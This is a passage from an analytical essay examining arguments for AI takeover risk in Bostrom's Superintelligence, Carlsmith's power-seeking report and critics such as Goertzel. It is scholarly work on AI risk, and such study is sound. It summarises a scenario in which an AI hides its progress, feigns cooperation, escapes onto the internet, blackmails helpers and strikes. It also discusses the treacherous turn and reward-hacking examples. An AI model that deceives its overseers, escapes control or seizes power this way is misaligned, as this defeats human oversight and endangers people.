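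*Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage 2015), a largely favourable review, collects three doubts about this step. The economist Robin Hanson argues that intelligence consists of many separate mental skills, so there is no one place to improve it and one project could hardly outpace the rest of the world. Katja Grace, who wrote a commentary on the book, found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology makes it improve faster. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suspects that growing complexity could stop machines from improving beyond some limit, which may apply to people too. These doubts don't rule out a fast takeoff, but Bostrom's argument for a single dominant project can't be much stronger than his argument for a fast or medium takeoff.

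AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* tries to answer another objection, that weaker parties would form coalitions against the leader. Chapter 5 mostly compares the leader with its nearest competitor, which isn't enough to answer this objection. If two rivals can combine their abilities, they outmatch a leader that is 1.7 times as capable as each of them.

Bostrom expects governments to try to nationalize any project they think is close to a takeoff, and says that a powerful state might destroy a foreign project it couldn't acquire. But governments might not notice a project in time, and he wrote in 2014 that intelligence agencies didn't seem to be looking very hard. The agent can count on that less now, because the UK government has been testing AI systems for dangerous cyber abilities since 2023.

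Bostrom's conclusion about medium takeoffs also becomes stronger between chapters 5 and 6. In chapter 5 he says that whether two projects take off together in a medium takeoff "could easily go either way", and he calls the example with the six-month lead a serious possibility. At the end of chapter 6 he writes that one project is likely to get a decisive strategic advantage if the takeoff is fast or medium. Chapter 6 contains no new argument about medium takeoffs that would justify the change.

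### Whether the winner would use its advantage

A project that could dominate the world might choose not to. From 1945 to 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and it didn't use them to set up a world government by force. Some people, including Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann, recommended threatening or launching a first strike. Under the Baruch plan of 1946, the United States offered to hand nuclear technology to an international agency, but Stalin refused because the Soviet Union could easily be outvoted.

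Bostrom lists what might hold people back in such a position and argues that much of it needn't hold back an AI. People usually value extra resources less the more they have. A state, for example, won't normally risk all its territory for a 10 per cent chance of ten times as much. A linear agent like the pi agent would not share this caution. People also follow moral rules that forbid some actions whatever their benefits, and they are often unsure what seizing power would lead to.

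Conspirators have to worry about each other too. If 60 people out of 100 can seize power and exclude the rest, 35 of the 60 may then exclude the other 25. A single unified AI would not face this problem, but an alliance of AIs would. Finally, war is destructive, but Bostrom observes that this would matter much less to a power that could disarm everyone else at the press of a button.

This argument supports the conflict premise, which the 2012 paper left conditional. It is a good argument for an agent that already has an overwhelming advantage and a goal like the pi agent's. It doesn't show that an AI would lack moral restraints, or that the premise holds before the agent has the advantage, when it could lose everything if an attempt failed.

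### Superpowers and the takeover scenario

In chapter 5, the advantage belongs to a project, which at first means the people running it. In chapter 6, Bostrom argues that the AI could take it from them. He describes six "superpowers": improving its own intelligence, strategizing, manipulating people, hacking, developing technology and producing wealth. An agent with only some of these could use them to get the others. For instance, an agent that was very good at improving AI but bad at dealing with people could build itself the social skills.

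Bostrom's definition of a superpower already includes part of what he needs to show. An agent has the technology research superpower only if it is substantially better at technology research than the rest of the world combined, and the same standard applies to improving intelligence and producing wealth. At most one agent can meet this standard in a given area. Bostrom also says that any full-blown superintelligence would have all six superpowers, but this is true only of a superintelligence without an equal, because if two equally capable ones existed, neither could exceed the rest of the world combined.

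In the takeover scenario, Bostrom supposes that the AI has "as yet no peers". It first improves itself until it is far more capable than its programmers. It then hides its progress, pretends to be cooperative and escapes onto the internet by hacking or persuading somebody to help. After secretly acquiring money, computers and weapons, it strikes, perhaps killing everyone at once. If it were sure that nobody could interfere, it might skip the strike and cover the planet with solar panels and computing centres.

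Bostrom borrows a more detailed version from Yudkowsky. The AI works out how to design proteins that do particular jobs and emails the DNA sequences to laboratories that make such molecules to order. A person it has paid, blackmailed or fooled mixes the vials that arrive. The mixture forms a primitive machine that builds better machines, eventually leading to molecular nanotechnology. Bostrom says that one human helper would probably be enough, since a superintelligence's power comes from its intelligence.

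The scenario improves on the paper because it describes steps that readers can examine. It supports the timing claim most, since opponents can't respond to a plan they haven't noticed. The construction claim remains weak. Ordering the DNA and finding a helper are easy to imagine, but the scenario covers the step from a beaker of proteins to advanced nanotechnology in only a couple of sentences. Bostrom intends the details as an illustration and expects a superintelligence to find a better plan than any human could. That expectation is reasonable if a feasible plan exists, but it can't show that one does.

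A superpower can depend on people's cooperation, as an exchange between readers shows in *Superintelligence 8*, a post for an online reading group on the book. One reader feared that an AI could trade well enough to gather a large share of the world's wealth. Another replied that people would close the stock markets before they let one trader become that dominant. The AI would still be as skilled at trading, but it could no longer use that skill to make money.

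### A threshold that assumes no opponents

In chapter 6, Bostrom also defines how much ability an agent needs at the start, which he calls the "wise-singleton sustainability threshold". An agent is above it if it could colonize and rebuild a large part of the accessible universe, provided that it were patient and careful about risks to its own existence, and faced "no intelligent opposition or competition".

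Bostrom argues that the threshold is low. Humanity today is well above it, since a patient world government could develop safe technologies first and leave dangerous ones until it was ready. He suggests that humans passed it 20,000 years ago, when they had fire and stone axes, because they had an excellent chance of surviving to the present.

This example illustrates how little ability an agent needs if it has no opponents, but the conclusion depends heavily on that condition. A band of hunters that could eventually settle the stars if nobody interfered might still lose a fight with the band in the next valley. Knowing that the pi agent is above the threshold therefore gives us almost no evidence about whether it would beat its developers. Bostrom acknowledges that an agent's effective power depends on its competitors' abilities as well as its own.

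Bostrom's estimate of what the winner would get is more useful to the forecast. He calculates that a computer powered by all the light of a star like the Sun could perform about 10^47 operations a second, and that the accessible universe could support at least 10^85 operations in total. A typical star shines steadily for about 10^18 seconds, so the Sun alone would provide about 10^65 operations. Even if people promised the pi agent all of the Sun's energy, and a failed takeover would leave it with nothing, it would prefer to attempt a takeover if it valued operations linearly and its chance of success were above 10^-20. An offer that is generous in human terms would therefore do very little to make this agent peaceful.

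### Goertzel's objections

Goertzel (2015), who is trying to build general AI himself, objects to the book in *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials*. He agrees that superintelligence is very likely possible, and that the gap between it and us could be more like the gap between Einstein and a mouse than between Einstein and a village idiot, but he disagrees that the result would quite likely be human extinction.

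Goertzel's most basic complaint is that Bostrom shows something to be possible and then discusses it as if it were likely. Chapter 8 is titled "Is the default outcome doom?", and Goertzel reads its answer as little more than "maybe". The book's treatment of medium takeoffs supports his complaint. But Bostrom warns in his preface that he chose words like "might" and "probably" deliberately, and Goertzel finds no sentence in which Bostrom says outright that ordinary AI development would probably kill everyone. The complaint is therefore much stronger against readers who take the book as a firm forecast than against Bostrom's own claims.

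Goertzel makes a similar complaint about the phrase "broad spectrum" in the convergence thesis. It could mean 90 per cent of agents or 0.01 per cent, and he thinks nobody knows enough to say which. Even a reliable figure for all possible minds might not help, because an AI will develop from how people build, teach and use it rather than being picked at random from those minds.

*Artificial Intelligence: Arguments for Catastrophic Risk*, a survey by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), accepts that people who argue for the danger should pay more attention to the goals that real systems are likely to have. It also includes examples that support the best reply to this criticism. Developers rewarded one system for points in a boat-racing game, and it steered in circles to collect them without winning the race. People trained both this system and the agent that kept collecting keys, but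 neither learned quite what they wanted.

These examples show that human teaching doesn't guarantee the intended goal, but not that an unintended goal would usually be dangerous. Thorstad's criticism of the pursuit premise is similar. Goertzel's objection therefore still applies to any claim about how common dangerous agents would be, but it can't justify confidence that they would be rare.

Goertzel also suspects that the convergent subgoals are really human concerns. He compares Bostrom to a dog that expects a superintelligent dog to care mainly about sex, meat and running around in fields. Bostrom can reply that he derives the subgoals from what would be useful to the pi agent, which could use computers whether or not it resembled a human. But he concedes in chapter 7 that a very intelligent agent might discover important reasons that nobody has thought of, so the comparison has some force.

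Goertzel thinks that if several AIs competed, the winners might be those that didn't insist on preserving themselves or their goals, because they could design more powerful successors without needing them to be similar. This is a fair challenge to two of the five subgoals. But it doesn't make people safer, since a successor designed only to win might have no more use for people than the pi agent does. A singleton also wouldn't face this competition.

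He hopes that open-source development will produce many AIs that balance one another. That would directly challenge the no-rivals premise, but he adds that the AIs might fuse into a single network of minds, and then they would no longer be rivals. He also proposes an "AGI Nanny" to protect humanity from dangerous technologies. To police the whole world, it would need much of the power that he doubts the pi agent would get.

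Goertzel's last objection is to the treacherous turn, which Bostrom describes in chapter 8. In it, an AI cooperates while it is weak and attacks without warning once it is strong enough to form a singleton. Goertzel sees no particular reason to expect this and suggests testing less intelligent systems to find out when they behave this way. The threshold rule provides a reason, since an agent that expects its chance of winning to rise may do better to wait. The rule doesn't determine how many agents would be in that position, but experiments could help estimate it.

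### Carlsmith's argument without a single winner

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) breaks the argument into six premises and gives each a probability. He concentrates less than some earlier writers on very rapid progress, self-improving AI or one actor dominating the world. Unlike what others sometimes do, he does not treat a sudden or concentrated takeoff as essential to the argument.

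The systems he has in mind outperform the best humans at some tasks that give significant power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. They also make plans to achieve objectives, and understand reasonably well what they would gain from having power over people. Each probability in the table is conditional on the premises above it being true.

| Premise | Carlsmith's 2021 estimate |
|---|---|
| By 2070, people can build such systems at an affordable price | 65% |
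| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build ones that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of them seek power in ways that together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

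Multiplying the six estimates gives about 5 per cent. In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10 per cent. Increasing the fifth estimate from 40 to 80 per cent would alone produce that change, so the total depends heavily on whether people could stop the systems.

Carlsmith's own statement of the fifth premise includes the words "in aggregate", so no single system has to defeat everybody else. If rival warlords divide a country, the inhabitants have lost control of it, even though no warlord controls all of it and the warlords may spend most of their time fighting each other. In the same way, people could lose power to a hundred AI systems that never form an alliance.

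This also weakens the capability premise. Each system has to be better than the best humans at some important tasks, but it doesn't have to be more capable than the rest of the world combined. Like Davis, Carlsmith is cautious about arguing from intelligence to power, and he notes that the most powerful human actors have been groups with technology, not unaided individuals. The scale premise is weaker too, because the systems need only take enough power to disempower people.

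But Carlsmith needs premises that Bostrom could leave out by stipulating a superintelligent agent whose goal is to calculate pi. Carlsmith's argument requires that companies and governments want powerful AI systems and use them despite the danger, and that safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones. It also requires that people fail to correct the problem even after very costly failures. That is harder to believe if the trouble develops slowly, because a trillion dollars of damage would be difficult to overlook.

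Carlsmith partly answers this. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't actively resist cleanup. An AI that seeks power would work against the people trying to contain it, perhaps with more skill than they have. This explains why a response could fail but doesn't show that it probably would, which is consistent with his estimate of 40 per cent.

The argument therefore still needs something like the no-rivals premise. People must be unable to stop all the power-seeking systems together, even with help from the AIs that remain on their side, but they don't have to be weaker than every AI individually. If most of the strongest systems stay reliable, the premise fails. Competition among unreliable ones is less reassuring, because an AI that stops a rival from taking a power station may be trying to take the station itself.

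### Stating convergence without the singleton

Later statements of the convergence thesis usually omit the singleton condition. Bales and colleagues describe it as the claim that acquiring resources, improving oneself and resisting shutdown are useful for a wide variety of final goals. Carlsmith hypothesizes that suitably intelligent and strategic agents will, by default, have reasons to gain and maintain power.

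Neither misquotes Bostrom, who attached the condition only to the claim about acquiring resources *without limit*. The modest version of the thesis does not need the condition, because an agent with powerful neighbours can still have a reason to want more computers.

The condition becomes necessary once the thesis sets no limit on the resources sought. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence": The Central Argument*, the diagram of the book's reasoning, states the thesis as the claim that all superintelligent systems are likely to seek as many physical resources as possible, whatever their final goals. That claim is broader than anything in Bostrom's own statement of the thesis, and his argument for it covers only a singleton. The diagram's separate premise about superpower partly makes up for this, because an agent that can take control of every resource on earth has no effective opposition there.

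Bales and colleagues describe three ways AIs might get power, so their argument doesn't depend on one dominant agent. The first is Bostrom's, in which a system is far more capable than people. In the second, people make so many copies of capable systems that the copies could seize power together. This replaces the premise that the agent has no rivals with the assumption that the copies would cooperate. In the third, people hand over power because the systems are useful, as when an army lets an AI control its drones.

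An AI that is handed power doesn't have to defeat anyone to get it, so rivals may not prevent the handover and could even speed it up. A general who fears that the enemy's drones react faster has a reason to give an AI control of his own drones. But the AI would have to keep its power when people wanted it back, and then it would matter whether anybody could stop it.

The table compares the three versions of the argument. The first six rows list the premises of the forecast about the pi agent. The last two list premises that Bostrom could set aside in 2012 by supposing that the pi agent existed.

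| Premise | 2012 paper | 2014 book | 2021 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| More resources or power would help the agent | Argued | Argued in much the same way | Argued for power in general |
| Pursuit | Asserted, with a short argument | Much the same | Needed only for some of the systems in use |
| Scale | Argued for a singleton | Argued for an agent without opponents | Weakened: the systems together take enough to disempower humanity |
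| Capability | Asserted as a possibility | Argued, but with little on how the agent builds its technology | Weakened: each system beats the best humans at some important tasks |
| No rivals | Supposed for the singleton, missing from the Conclusions | Argued for other AI projects if the takeoff is fast enough; weakly supported for governments and coalitions | Replaced: people can't stop all the power-seeking systems together |
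| Conflict | Conditional | Argued for an agent with an overwhelming advantage | Needed for the systems that seek power over people |
| Somebody builds and uses such a system | Assumed | Argued that somebody could build one | Argued, with a probability |
| Its goals are dangerous | Possible | Made more plausible by the ease of building in simple goals | Argued, with a probability |
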